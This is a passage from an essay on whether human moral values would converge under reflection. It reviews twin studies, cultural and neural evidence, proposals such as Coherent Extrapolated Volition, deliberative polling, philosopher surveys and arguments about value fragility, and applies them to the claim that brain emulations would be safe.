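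Better measurement can change these estimates considerably. An earlier study by Kandler's group combined people's descriptions of themselves with descriptions by others who knew them, which removed much of the measurement error. The correlations for authoritarianism were 0.88 for identical twins and 0.60 for fraternal twins. Under the simple formulas, these correlations give estimates of 56 per cent for genes, 32 per cent for shared environment and 12 per cent for non-shared environment. The shared estimate is probably too high, because the twins' parents resembled each other (a correlation of 0.45). Even so, genes and shared environment together seem to account for most of the differences in authoritarianism among these Germans.

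*Genetic and environmental influences on the stability of political attitudes* (Rasmussen, Weinschenk and colleagues, 2024) followed the same Danish twins over ten years. It found that both genes and environment helped keep their ideology stable, but only environment explained how it changed. Shared environment explained the changes in twins' views on social questions such as crime, homosexuality and national customs. On economic questions, experiences that only one twin had also played a part. The youngest participants were already about 19 at the first survey in 2009, according to the dates in *Twin study sheds light on what influences shifts in political ideology* (Dolan, 2024), so the shared environment can't consist only of the home they grew up in. It likely also includes mutual friends and events that affected both twins.

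The sources of stability also differ between places. *Sources of Stability in Social and Economic Ideological Orientations*, by Ksiazkiewicz, Klemmensen and colleagues, compared Danish and American twins over three to four years. Genes helped keep economic views stable only in the American group. Shared surroundings helped keep social views stable only in the Danish group, which was also younger. Heritability therefore describes a particular population at a particular time and can differ between countries.

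### What this does to the argument from disagreement

In twin studies, differences between family homes explain little of why people within one society differ in most of their values, including benevolence and achievement in children and willingness to do harm for a greater good in adults. This is the usual pattern for psychological traits. *Justice sensitivity is undergirded by separate heritable motivations* puts the typical contribution of shared environment at less than 15 per cent, and that of genes at between 30 and 60 per cent. The family home therefore gives little support to the argument that upbringing, rather than neural design, shapes people's values, except perhaps for attitudes like authoritarianism.

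Other experiences remain a strong alternative to neural design as an explanation for moral differences. Non-shared environment usually accounts for the largest share of the variation, or close to it. It includes friends, illnesses, jobs, and the different ways the same parents affect two children. It also includes chance events in brain development before birth, which are neither genes nor experience in the ordinary sense.

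The heritability estimates suggest that the argument's first premise, that humans share an architecture, is only roughly true. If genes account for a third or more of the differences in people's values, inherited differences probably make their brains work differently in ways that affect those values. This is consistent with Tooby and Cosmides, who expected everyone to have the same complex machinery with slightly different settings. Heritability doesn't prove that a gene acts directly on the brain's moral machinery, since genes that affect a person's looks or health can also influence their values by changing how others treat them. But some of the disagreement that the argument attributes to different lives must come from differences in inherited design.

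Identical twins largely avoid this problem, because they have practically the same inherited design. When identical twins' values correlate at 0.45, the typical difference between a pair is √(1 − 0.45), or 74 per cent, of the typical difference between two strangers from the same population. In the German study of children, the figure for the average value would still be 71 per cent after correction for unreliable scales, even though the twins shared parents as well as genes. That correction doesn't remove ordinary day-to-day changes in a person's answers.

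Authoritarianism is one exception. With the more accurate measure, the typical difference between identical twins falls to about 35 per cent of the difference between strangers. If better measurement showed the same for other values, the argument from disagreement would have to rely much more on differences in genes and family than on individual experience.

### Why twins cannot measure culture

Twin studies nearly always take place within one country. The twins in a German sample go to German schools and live under German law, so the study cannot detect any effect that German culture has on all of them equally, just as it cannot detect the effects of their shared brain architecture.

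Suppose the invented honesty study took place in two countries, with correlations of 0.45 and 0.25 in each, and people in one country scored one standard deviation higher purely because of culture. A researcher in either country would find a shared environment of 5 per cent and might conclude that surroundings hardly matter. If the researcher pooled equal numbers of twins from both countries, the correlations would rise to 0.56 and 0.40, because both twins in a pair come from the same country. The formulas would now give 32 per cent for heritability, 24 per cent for shared environment and 44 per cent for non-shared environment, even though nobody's values had changed. The pooled study would still not prove that culture caused the gap, since inherited differences between the two populations would raise both correlations in the same way.

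Migrants help to separate genetic from cultural explanations, because they change countries without changing their genes. Norris and Inglehart (2012) found in *Muslim Integration into Western Cultures* that the basic social values of Muslim migrants in Western countries were, on average, about midway between those common in Muslim-majority countries and those common in the countries where the migrants had settled. Some migrants may have left because they already disagreed with their neighbours, so the comparison probably overstates how much migration changed them. But such selection is unlikely to explain the entire gap between migrants and people in Muslim-majority countries.

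Migrants also keep some of the views common in their home countries. *Culture, Context, and the Taste for Redistribution* (Luttmer and Singhal, 2011) found that immigrants in Europe tended to favour more income redistribution if they came from countries where people favour more of it. This held among immigrants living in the same country, and to some extent among their children. Because parents pass on genes as well as opinions, the children's views are weaker evidence of cultural influence than a change in a migrant's own views.

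Changes between generations provide even clearer evidence, because the genes of a large population change very little in a few decades. Gallup found that 4 per cent of Americans approved of marriage between Black and white people in 1958, and 94 per cent did in 2021. A twin study might have found the same heritability in either year, because heritability concerns differences between people and is unaffected by a change that moves everyone. The rising acceptance of pushing the large person in Footbridge is another example, from a less familiar case.

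Comparing old and young people at one time is less conclusive. Zakharin and Bates, in *Age, gender, and score distributions of moral foundations*, surveyed 835 Americans and 1,659 people in Britain. In both countries, older participants cared more about proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity, with the oldest scoring about 0.75 of a standard deviation higher than the youngest. People may come to care more about these things as they age, or earlier generations may always have cared more. A survey that follows the same people over time could distinguish the two.

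Culture therefore probably influences moral views much more than the small estimates for shared environment suggest. It can also produce agreement that seems to come from the brain's structure. If nearly everyone in a country opposes some practice, the reason may be that they have human brains or that they grew up there, and finding out which requires comparing them with people from other places or times.

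### Differences in the brain itself

Injuries show more directly that a change in the brain can alter moral judgments. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead and above the eyes, helps bring emotion into decisions. In *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (2007), Koenigs, Young and colleagues gave dilemmas to six people with damage to this area on both sides of the brain. These patients were more willing than healthy people, and than people with injuries elsewhere in the brain, to approve of a direct, distressing harm that would save more lives, such as smothering a baby whose crying would give away a group in hiding. They judged less personal dilemmas much as the other participants did.

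This gives the safety claim some support, because an intact human architecture apparently makes people reluctant to do certain kinds of harm, and the reluctance weakens when part of the architecture is missing. But the patients had normal intelligence and still knew the usual moral rules, so an emulation with a comparable fault could also reason well and pass many tests before anyone noticed that its verdicts in hard cases had changed. There were only six patients, though, and nobody had recorded their answers to the dilemmas before they were injured.

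Differences between healthy brains are much harder to connect to values. A 2011 study of 90 young adults in London reported that conservatives had a larger amygdala, a region involved in fear and other emotions, while liberals had more grey matter in the anterior cingulate cortex, which helps to detect conflicts between responses. In *Is political ideology correlated with brain structure?* (2024), Petropoulos Petalas, Schumacher and Scholte repeated the test with 928 Dutch people, following a plan they had registered in advance. They found the amygdala link again, but much weaker, and did not find the link with the anterior cingulate cortex.

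The visible differences in structure between liberal and conservative brains are slight, and the direction of causation is unclear. A larger amygdala might incline someone towards conservatism, or years of attending to threats might enlarge the amygdala. These differences are therefore weak evidence that people disagree because they inherited different architectures. Inherited architecture could still be a cause, since most of what distinguishes one brain from another is in connections too fine for an ordinary scanner to detect.

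In *Moral foundations elicit shared and dissociable cortical activation modulated by political ideology* (2023), Hopp, Amir and colleagues scanned the brains of 64 people as they judged short descriptions of wrongdoing. Judging moral violations, more than judging breaches of convention, activated areas that people use to think about other minds. Within this shared activity, each type of violation, such as harm or disloyalty, had its own pattern, and the brain's responses to these violations differed between liberals and conservatives.

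This is what one would expect if people use the same machinery for moral judgment but fill it with different contents. Differences in what people have learned are also differences in their brains, so the political differences can show up in a brain scan without being differences in architecture. Scans of a French speaker and a Japanese speaker listening to French would differ too.

### Whether experience or genes build values

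Researchers disagree about how brains with a common architecture acquire their values. *The shard theory of human values* (2022), by the AI safety researchers Pope and Turner, proposes that genes specify the brain's learning rules and some fairly simple reward circuits, while much of the cortex begins without detailed content. On this account, when a baby drinks juice and finds the taste rewarding, the brain strengthens whatever processes led to the drink. After many such episodes, the baby has what Pope and Turner call a shard, a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in situations like those that formed it. In this theory, a person's values consist of many shards, which may compete or cooperate.

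If shard theory is right, brain architecture alone could not fix how a person's values extend to new cases. The woman who values honesty might have acquired one shard from owning up to things she had broken and another from being kind to people in distress. Her verdict on the letters in her father's voice would depend on which shards the proposal activated and how strong they were. Her brother could have the same learning rules and reward circuits but reach the opposite verdict because his history was different.

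In *The heritability of human values* (2022), the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller used behaviour genetics to criticise the theory that values come from experience acting on simple reward circuits that everyone shares. He argued that twin studies have found genetic influences on nearly every kind of value they have examined, including quite specific political and religious attitudes. If the theory were right, identical twins should not be so much more alike than fraternal twins. Miller added that the heritability of many psychological traits rises with age, whereas one might expect it to fall if each year added more of a person's own experience to a common starting point.

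The evidence that genetic influence on values grows with age is mixed. Earlier research that Kandler and colleagues review found very little genetic influence on liberalism and conservatism among adolescents but a substantial influence after age 21, as Miller would expect. Their own German data showed no significant increase in genetic influence on authoritarianism or social dominance between ages 15 and 27.

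A defender of shard theory can also accept that values are heritable. Reward circuits may vary in sensitivity, so a child who finds another's tears unusually upsetting may learn more from each playground quarrel. Genes also influence which experiences people seek out, and the effects of those experiences appear as genetic in twin studies. Heritable values could therefore still come from reinforced experience. The low figures for shared environment don't refute the theory either, because a person's history of rewards is mostly non-shared and culture varies little among the twins studied.

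This reply seems right, but it makes inherited differences between brains part of the explanation, so a defender of the theory can no longer treat everyone as starting from the same design. The theory would also have to explain which differences in reward could make one person defer to authority and another resist it. Otherwise, the theory would be compatible with almost any estimate of heritability.

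Identical twins who grew up in different societies would offer a better test. If their values resembled those of the people around them much more than each other's, that would count against a strong version of Miller's view. If their values stayed similar despite very different histories of reward, that would be hard to reconcile with shard theory. Such twins are rare, and most of those studied grew up in similar countries, so ordinary twin data will probably not settle the question.

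## Whether reflection brings people's values together

Genes, experience and culture help explain how people came to disagree, but they might stop disagreeing if they thought about the questions more. Few people have spent an hour thinking about whether it is acceptable for a program to write letters in a dead man's voice. If the woman and her brother knew every relevant fact and could discuss it for a thousand years, they might agree.

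Idealized reflection is a hypothetical process in which a person thinks for as long as needed, with full information and no errors, about what to value. Convergence is the arrival of different people at the same values after such reflection. Write s for everything a person starts with, including present values, beliefs and habits of thought, and R(s) for the values that person would hold after reflecting by some procedure R. Human values converge if

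R(s) = R(s′) for any two people, who start from s and s′.

If the equation holds, people who disagree today would reach the same values through reflection, and a defender of the safety claim could say that an emulation would too, given time to think. The equation fails if two people's reflected values differ, or if a single person has no definite R(s). The second could happen because ruling out errors may still leave many ways of reflecting, and these might lead the same person to different values.

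### Agreement in the past

The philosopher Michael Smith argued in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that fully rational people would come to want the same things. He based this partly on history. Disputes about slavery, workers' rights and women's rights once seemed as hard to resolve as any today, yet argument helped to end many of them. Smith thought the best explanation was that moral argument gradually uncovers moral truths.

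Hassan, in *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, accepts for the sake of argument that moral agreement has grown, but doubts that reasoning explains it. Speakers can win people over by eloquence or good looks, and dissenters may keep quiet for fear of standing out. In an experiment by the psychologist Muzafer Sherif, people in a dark room watched a stationary spot of light that seemed to move. They disagreed widely about its movement, but their descriptions became more alike once they had to give them in front of a group.

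Political power can also produce agreement. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse give the example of Mormon polygamy in *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025). Polygamy was a defining practice of the Mormon Church until the US government pressed the church to end it. In 1890 the church's president announced a revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Entrenched moral disputes can end, but showing that reflection ended any particular one requires detailed historical evidence.

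Smith no longer defends the argument. Smith (2024) explains in *Rethinking the Moral Problem* that the argument required convergence among all possible rational beings, because agreement among actual people could be an accident. If everyone alive happened to want only pleasure, they would agree, but possible people who wanted only something else would be no less rational. Smith had expected agreement to come from reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles and their judgments about cases until the two fit together. But the result depends on the premises people start with.

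Smith illustrates this with two imaginary philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, based on Peter Singer and T. M. Scanlon. Both are excellent philosophers, and each examines the other's premises and finds satisfactory grounds for rejecting them. Shinger ends up a utilitarian, who wants the greatest total welfare, and Shcanlon a contractualist, who looks for principles nobody could reasonably reject. One of them may have relied on a bad premise, but nobody can tell which without already knowing what is desirable, which convergence was supposed to establish. In 1994 Smith blamed failures to converge on group-think or intellectual arrogance. He now admits that he could not define either without assuming which conclusions were right.

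Smith still believes that all reflective agents have the same moral obligations, but he now derives them from what it is to be an agent. He ranks agents by how robustly they can recognize what they have reason to do and then do it, much as a parasite can be better or worse as a parasite depending on how well it feeds off its host. He argues that moral requirements follow from the best account of an ideal agent. This avoids starting from anyone's moral opinions, but someone could accept the ranking and still ask why they should want to rank highly.

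### Acting only where wishes agree

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed that a superintelligent AI should work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, had grown up further together and "were more the people we wished we were". The AI would act on those wishes only where they agreed, so the proposal needs less agreement than Smith's argument did.

In the simplest case, a man called Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in one sense he wants box B. In a harder case, Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts other people, when in fact Fred hates him. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he would be horrified at his own plan if he hated Steve less. Yudkowsky would not count the murder as part of what Fred wants on reflection.

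Extrapolating a person's wishes becomes less trustworthy the further it goes, and Yudkowsky suggests three rough measures of this. Spread is how unpredictable the extrapolated wish is, muddle is how much it contradicts itself, and distance is how hard it would be to explain to the person as they are now. Many people's wishes cohere when they agree strongly, with little spread or muddle, and nobody strongly objects. This differs from a majority vote because a strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent.

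In Yudkowsky's proposal, the AI should leave options open and wait for people to decide when their wishes don't cohere. It should also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about. Yudkowsky imagines that people's distant future selves will probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could understand. That would be a good reason to stop anyone from destroying all the cheesecakes, but a poor reason to fill people's lives with them. If humanity's wishes turned out to be too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down.

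Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, gives the example of people who all want to avoid being turned into paperclips but disagree about pizza toppings. The AI should protect them from the paperclip maximizer and let them choose their own pizza. If the extrapolation found no agreement even about the paperclips, the designers should suspect their definition of extrapolation. That seems reasonable in such an extreme case, but it gives designers an excuse to keep changing the definition until they like the answer. Arbital acknowledges that after a dozen attempts, the version that passed would probably be the first one whose remaining flaws were all hidden.

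Yudkowsky's proposal therefore assumes only that people's wishes after reflection would overlap enough to be useful, not that everyone's values would converge. Arbital calls it unlikely that every human has the same implicit moral questions. *CEV*, a forum post named after the proposal's initials, questions even the assumption of useful overlap, because people differ more in who they wish they were than in what they want when reality constrains them. It suggests finding the wishes that people already share and extrapolating only those. But this could preserve a shared mistake. In one of Arbital's examples, the ancient Greeks build a superintelligence and tell it to maximize glorious deaths in battle.

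### Minds with nothing to correct

The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about pleasure and pain in the usual way, except that he is indifferent to anything that will happen to him on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild pain on Wednesday. The philosopher Allan Gibbard imagined a version of the Roman emperor Caligula who is perfectly coherent and wants only to make other people suffer. This Caligula has no false beliefs and no conflicting desires, so more information and better reasoning would not change what he wants.

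Parfit thought it plainly irrational to be indifferent to what happens to oneself on future Tuesdays. Sharon Street disagreed in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), arguing that much depends on the details of the case. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) describes one version in which the man's preferences change at midnight, and he wakes on Tuesday regretting the agonizing operation he has scheduled. His earlier and later preferences conflict. If he stayed indifferent throughout Tuesday, he would have no such conflict, and it would be much harder to say what mistake he was making.

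These cases bear on a dispute about how much reasoning alone can achieve. Walden distinguishes practical reason as such, the capacity to deliberate that all rational agents share, from the particular attitudes each agent happens to have. Followers of Kant such as Christine Korsgaard think the shared capacity is enough to establish some substantive values. Street thinks values have to come from each person's particular attitudes. If she is right, two flawless reasoners who start with different attitudes can end up with different values.

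Coherent eccentrics are imaginary, and they show only that reflection need not bring all possible minds to the same values. Street allows that humans may share many reasons for action because they happen to start with similar attitudes and live in similar circumstances. A defender of the safety claim could build on this, since a shared human nature might bring people's values together where reason alone could not. But the defender would have to show that human starting points are similar enough, and it is hard to find evidence for this in present agreement.

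### How little reflection has happened so far

People with very different outlooks agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, but MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that these goods help with almost any goal. A hedonist values health because sick people suffer, while someone who thinks wellbeing consists in getting what one wants values it because sick people are less able to get what they want. Both can support the same hospitals for different reasons.

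Their agreement may not last once people have all the health and wealth they can use. With enough technology, the hedonist might want to replace ordinary lives with uniform bliss in which people hardly want anything. The other person could see this as worse than the lives people have now. Agreement about the experience machine broke down similarly once choosing reality meant giving up a great deal of pleasure.

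MacAskill and Moorhouse also point out that people have done very little moral reflection so far. Two people who leave the same spot and walk 10 metres must still be near each other, but after 100 miles they may not be. If their directions differ by 5 degrees, the distance between them after each has walked a distance d is

2d sin(2.5°) ≈ 0.087d,

which is less than a metre after 10 metres and almost 9 miles after 100. Present agreement could therefore reflect nothing more than a short walk.

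The comparison assumes that people walk over flat ground. If they were walking down into a valley, they would get closer together as they went. So the comparison shows that present agreement is weak evidence for convergence, but it gives no independent reason to expect people to diverge.

People who reflect may still differ over what MacAskill and Moorhouse call free parameters, which are choices that neither logic nor the facts seem to settle. Suppose two people reflect and both become utilitarians who care only about pleasure. They could still disagree about what pleasure is, which brains or machines produce it most efficiently, and which experiences are best, including experiences nobody has ever had. People with more complicated values must also decide how to trade one good against another, and whether more of the same good is worth as much as the first amount. If two people had a 90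 per cent chance of agreeing on each of 20 independent questions, they would agree on all of them only 12 per cent of the time (0.9²⁰). Real moral questions are not independent, so this figure only illustrates how two people can be likely to agree on each question but unlikely to agree on all of them.

People must also choose how to reflect, including how much weight to give their intuitions relative to simple principles, how to resolve contradictions in what they want, and how far to let an argument move them from their original views. The woman might reject any principle that required her to put words in her father's mouth, while her brother might accept such a principle if it explained enough of his other judgments, and neither would be making an error of fact or logic.

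Reflection may also fail to change what people do. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine someone about to buy their partner a birthday present who suspects that, after countless years of ethical thought, they would spend the money on strangers instead. Most people would probably still buy the present. Free parameters also make complete convergence look unlikely. How much any remaining differences would matter depends on how fragile value is and whether people could bargain over them.

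### Whether one person has a single answer

Carlsmith asks whether idealized reflection has a definite result even for one person. He imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" wants to fill the world with patterns of light that bounce off tiny machines, but cannot explain to the real Carlsmith why they are good. Carlsmith could create that world or one full of happy puppies. He isn't sure whether galaxy Joe has seen something precious or has turned into an alien.

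Whether reflection brings people's values together depends on which changes to a person count as improvements. Full information is an obvious requirement, but facts alone don't settle conflicts between the things a person values for their own sake. Carlsmith could rely on his present views about how to reflect, but those views may conflict or be mistaken. He could instead rely on the views he would have after reflection, but that is circular, and a brainwashed person might sincerely approve of having been brainwashed. Carlsmith also imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods but turns altruists into egoists. An altruist has to decide whether reflection should include reading it, and will judge the book differently after doing so.

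Lukas Gloor reaches a similar conclusion in *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*. He distinguishes conservative reflection, in which people protect convictions they already hold, from open-minded reflection, in which they learn as much as possible before forming any. Most people fall somewhere between the two. People who reflect open-mindedly must eventually become more conservative, or they would never reach an answer. But if there is no moral truth to recognize, nothing determines when they should do so.

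Someone who plans to reflect open-mindedly must still make many choices in advance. Years of solitude might distort their judgment, but any companions they choose will influence it. They must also decide whether to alter their own minds. The order in which they meet new arguments can affect which ones persuade them. Gloor imagines a person testing this by giving copies of themselves the same books in different orders. If such small changes lead to very different values, the person's reflected values are under-defined, meaning that nothing about the person determines a unique set of values as theirs.

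The equation for convergence then needs revising. Let E(s) be all the sets of values that someone who starts from s could reach by a defensible procedure. Full convergence requires E(s) to contain only one set of values, the same one for everyone. A weaker possibility is that the woman's E(s) and her brother's only overlap. They could then come to agree about the letters, but they might not, depending on which procedures they used.

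Under-defined values can still settle some questions. Carlsmith doubts that many of his possible reflected selves would want to torture cats, so torturing cats would be a mistake for him even if those selves disagreed about much else. This resembles the agreement on prohibitions that Yudkowsky's proposal relies on. For everything else, Carlsmith concludes that people must at some point decide what to value, because no hypothetical self can decide for them.

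### If there are moral truths, and if there are none

If moral realism is true, convergence is more likely. Parfit hoped for it, and thought that defenders of rival moral theories were climbing the same mountain on different sides. On Yudkowsky's proposal, people who considered every argument would have a good chance of finding the truth. Gloor thinks that if realism is true, people should keep an open mind until they know enough to recognize the right answer. Coherence would not be enough, because the coherent Caligula could reason flawlessly from his own values and still be wrong.

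MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that even if moral realism is true, people would be more likely to agree in belief than in action. The moral truth might strike most people as alien. If believing it necessarily motivated them to act on it, they might avoid finding out what it was. If believing it didn't, they could accept it and carry on as before, like people who believe they should give more to charity but don't.

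If realism is false, Caligula is not mistaken about anything, and people will converge only if they happen to start with similar attitudes and reflect in similar ways. MacAskill and Moorhouse see little reason to expect this. Gloor compares moral views to several complete mountains, and people can reasonably climb different ones. Someone who has already chosen a view would lose something by returning to open-minded reflection. Yudkowsky's proposal would still work wherever people's wishes overlapped. Smith's original position would be weakened most, because he held that nothing is objectively desirable unless all ideal reasoners would want it.

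Realism supports the safety claim less than it first appears to. If people converge because there is a truth to find, a mind with a quite different architecture might find it too. A human brain is an advantage only if humans would converge with one another and minds of other designs would not. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention this possibility, but they think shared human preferences are far too weak to settle all the free parameters.

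### A weekend of discussion

Researchers can study what happens when people think a little harder than usual, though they can't observe idealized reflection. The political scientist James Fishkin developed one method for this, the deliberative poll. A random sample of the public answers a questionnaire, reads balanced briefing material, discusses the issues in moderated small groups, questions experts, and then answers the questionnaire again.

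Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, describe a poll that brought together more than 500 American voters for a long weekend in 2019. Before the weekend, 79 per cent of the Republicans thought undocumented immigrants should have to return home before applying to live and work in the United States, and afterwards 40 per cent did. Support among Democrats for giving every child a government bond at birth fell from 62 to 21 per cent. Democrats and Republicans who attended moved closer together than those in a control group who stayed at home and answered the same questions.

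These are large changes for one weekend. But the questions were about policies, and people can change their minds about a policy when they learn what it costs or whom it affects, without changing their values. The result suggests much political disagreement is not fundamental. It doesn't show whether people would agree about an embryo in a dish once they had the same facts.

The effect of discussion also depends on who takes part. In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie put 63 Colorado residents into small groups to discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions. The groups from liberal Boulder became more liberal and those from conservative Colorado Springs became more conservative. Members of each group came to agree more with one another, while the views of the two cities' groups moved further apart. These groups had no balanced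 briefing material or expert panels and contained mostly like-minded people, which probably explains why the result differed from Fishkin's.

Fishkin's method does not reliably produce agreement either. In *Deliberative Distortions?* (2022), Luskin, Sood and colleagues examined 2,601 cases from 21 deliberative polls, counting each small group's discussion of each issue as one case. They found no strong or routine tendency for group members' views to become more alike, or for groups to move towards the nearer extreme. They welcomed this because it suggests that people were not just giving in to social pressure. But it also means that well-informed discussion often leaves people about as far apart as before.

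Deliberation may be better at getting people to agree on what their disagreement is about than at resolving it. In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, List, Luskin and colleagues (2013) found that after deliberative polls more people ranked the options along a common scale, such as from least to most government spending, even if they preferred different points on it. The effect was stronger for less familiar issues. Answers to the trolley problem also combine a shared ranking with different verdicts.

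### Whether better reasoners agree more

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) found in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* that people who were good at reasoning agreed less than others, though they might be expected to agree more if reflection brings people together. They showed 1,111 Americans a table of results from a made-up study. In one version, 223 of 298 patients who used a skin cream got better (75 per cent), compared with 107 of 128 who did not (84 per cent). More people got better with the cream, but the proportion was lower, so the cream seemed to do harm. In another version, a similar table showed whether crime had fallen in cities that banned people from carrying concealed handguns.

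People who were good with numbers were more likely to read the skin cream table correctly. With the handgun table, partisans did better when the correct answer suited their politics. This advantage was an estimated 25 percentage points among those who were poor with numbers and 45 points among those who were good with them. Kahan and his colleagues concluded that skilled reasoners use their skill to question the obvious answer mainly when they dislike it.

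Later studies have cast doubt on this. *A Preregistered Replication of Motivated Numeracy* (Persson, Andersson and colleagues, 2021) repeated the experiment and did not find clear evidence that bias grew with numerical skill. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) found no link between the two in *No Association between Numerical Ability and Politically Motivated Reasoning in a Large US Probability Sample*. Together with the earlier finding that better reasoners of all political views generally accept the science, these results make it unlikely that reasoning ability usually drives people apart.

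That removes one objection to convergence but adds little support for it. The handgun table had a right answer that anyone could work out, so people who agree about it are agreeing about facts. A person's numerical skill doesn't show how they would weigh honesty against comfort once the facts were clear.

### What a career of reflection does

Moral philosophers come closer to idealized reflection than people at a weekend event, because they spend decades on these questions and know the main arguments on every side. For *Philosophers on Philosophy* (2023), David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed 1,785 philosophers in 2020 on the website PhilPapers. The table shows the percentages who accepted or leaned towards each answer. The rest were undecided, rejected the question or gave some other reply.

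| Question | Answer | Opposite answer |
|---|---|---|
| Divert the trolley in Switch? | Yes, 63% | No, 13% |
| Push in Footbridge? | Yes, 22% | No, 56% |
| Enter the experience machine? | Yes, 13% | No, 77% |
| Is human genetic engineering permissible? | Yes, 64% | No, 19% |
| Does a person survive mind uploading? | Yes, 27% | No, 54% |
| Is moral realism true? | Yes, 62% | No, 26% |

Two philosophers picked at random from those who took a side on Switch would disagree 28 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent for two people from the average country in the 42-country study. On Footbridge, the figures are 41 per cent for philosophers and 50 per cent for the public. The questions were worded differently, and the public couldn't remain undecided, so these small gaps may mean nothing. Professional reflection reduces disagreement about these cases only slightly, if at all.

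Philosophers are just as divided about general theories. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, which let respondents choose more than one theory, 37 per cent favoured virtue ethics, 32 per cent deontology (which holds that some acts are wrong whatever their results) and 31 per cent consequentialism (which judges acts only by their results). In the first survey, in 2009, no theory had more than 26 per cent support, so none had a majority in either year.

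This evidence probably overstates how much disagreement remains after reflection. Bourget and Chalmers chose questions that philosophers dispute and left out the many moral claims they all accept. Philosophers also build careers by finding fault with one another's arguments. But most of them had a similar education and work in the same intellectual tradition, which should make them agree more than reflective people from different cultures would.

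Philosophers' moral reflection also seems to depend partly on the order in which they consider cases. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave pairs of moral cases in different orders to 324 philosophers, 753 other academics and 1,389 people outside universities. The order affected philosophers' judgments roughly as much as everyone else's. It also affected which general principles the philosophers later endorsed, such as the principle that it is worse to harm someone as a means than as a side effect.

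In a second experiment, reported in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait and encouraged them to think about other versions of the case before answering. This did not reduce the effect of order, and philosophers who claimed expertise on the issue were as susceptible as the rest. Even a professor of ethics could therefore reach different verdicts depending on whether she thought first of a forged letter or of an actor playing a historical figure.

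A defender of convergence can say that order effects are errors, which idealized reflection would remove by definition. A reflector with unlimited time could consider the cases in every order. But if different orders gave different answers, the reflector would still need a method for choosing among the answers or combining them, and picking that method is another of Gloor's judgment calls.

The defender can also say that humans are bad at philosophy. In a passage that MacAskill and Moorhouse quote, Bostrom speculates that the human cortex may be unsuited to it, and compares celebrated philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs. If so, a better mind might find agreement where philosophers have failed, and their disagreement is weak evidence about where ideal reflection would lead. But this defence weakens the hope that an emulation will be safe because it has a human brain. The emulation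 would have the same cortex, so it might reflect no better than philosophers do, however long it thought.

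## How much small differences in values matter

If reflection leaves people with slightly different values, the differences matter more when people have more power to act on their values. When the woman and her brother disagree about a letter in their dead father's voice, the likely result is a family quarrel. The harm could be far greater if one of them could permanently rearrange everything within reach to suit their values.

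### Three claims about divergence

Carlsmith distinguishes three claims about what to expect, by default, of two agents A and B:

- Value fragility: if A's and B's values after reflection differ slightly, a future optimized very intensely for A's values will be worth quite little by B's.
- Extremely non-convergent reflection: if A and B differ slightly in the desires, preferences and convictions they have now, their values will still differ at least somewhat after reflection.
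- Real-world divergence: if A and B differ slightly in the desires, preferences and convictions they have now, a future optimized very intensely for A's values after reflection will be worth quite little by B's.

Value fragility can be true even if extremely non-convergent reflection is false. Slightly different values might lead to terribly different futures, while everyone reflects their way to the same values and never meets the problem. It can also be the other way round, with everyone keeping slightly different values but finding one another's ideal futures nearly as good as their own. If both claims are true, real-world divergence follows. People who differ slightly now will have different values after reflection, and those differences will make one person's ideal future nearly worthless to another. (Reflection might leave them with large differences instead of slight ones, but that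 would presumably make things worse.)

Small differences in values could cause harm without any reflection, since a powerful person might act on values they had never examined. But they would do so only under intense optimization. People with similar values tend to want similar things when their options are limited, and Carlsmith thinks their choices diverge much only under a fairly extreme search for the best option.

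### An argument with no exemption for humans

Yudkowsky defended value fragility by listing single changes to human values that he thought would ruin the future. If people lost their capacity for boredom, they might replay one excellent experience forever. If they stopped caring about contact with reality, they might spend their lives in experience machines. The researcher Katja Grace replied that these are very particular small changes. She pointed out that a face looks wrong without a nose, but programs that learn to draw faces hardly ever leave it out.

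Carlsmith's best candidate for a more general argument is Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) distinguishes several ways this can happen. In regressional Goodhart, the measure and the goal are imperfectly correlated, so the option that scores best on the measure is usually a little worse than its score suggests. In extremal Goodhart, the search reaches options outside the range in which the correlation held.

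The argument for value fragility relies on extremal Goodhart, in which two people's values can agree about the options people ordinarily consider but diverge across the far larger set that a powerful optimizer considers. If A's and B's values are uncorrelated across that larger set, B learns nothing about how good a future is from the fact that it is the best possible by A's values. B should expect it to be about as good as a future picked at random, and most people would see little value in a random arrangement of matter.

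In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith points out that this argument applies to any difference in values, however small, including differences between humans. Some of his friends think it would be fine to repeat the best experience endlessly or to live in an experience machine. If they still thought so after reflection, their ideal futures would fail Yudkowsky's standard, as the paperclip maximizer's would. Classical and negative utilitarians think in similar ways and read the same blogs, but with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering, might prefer it empty.

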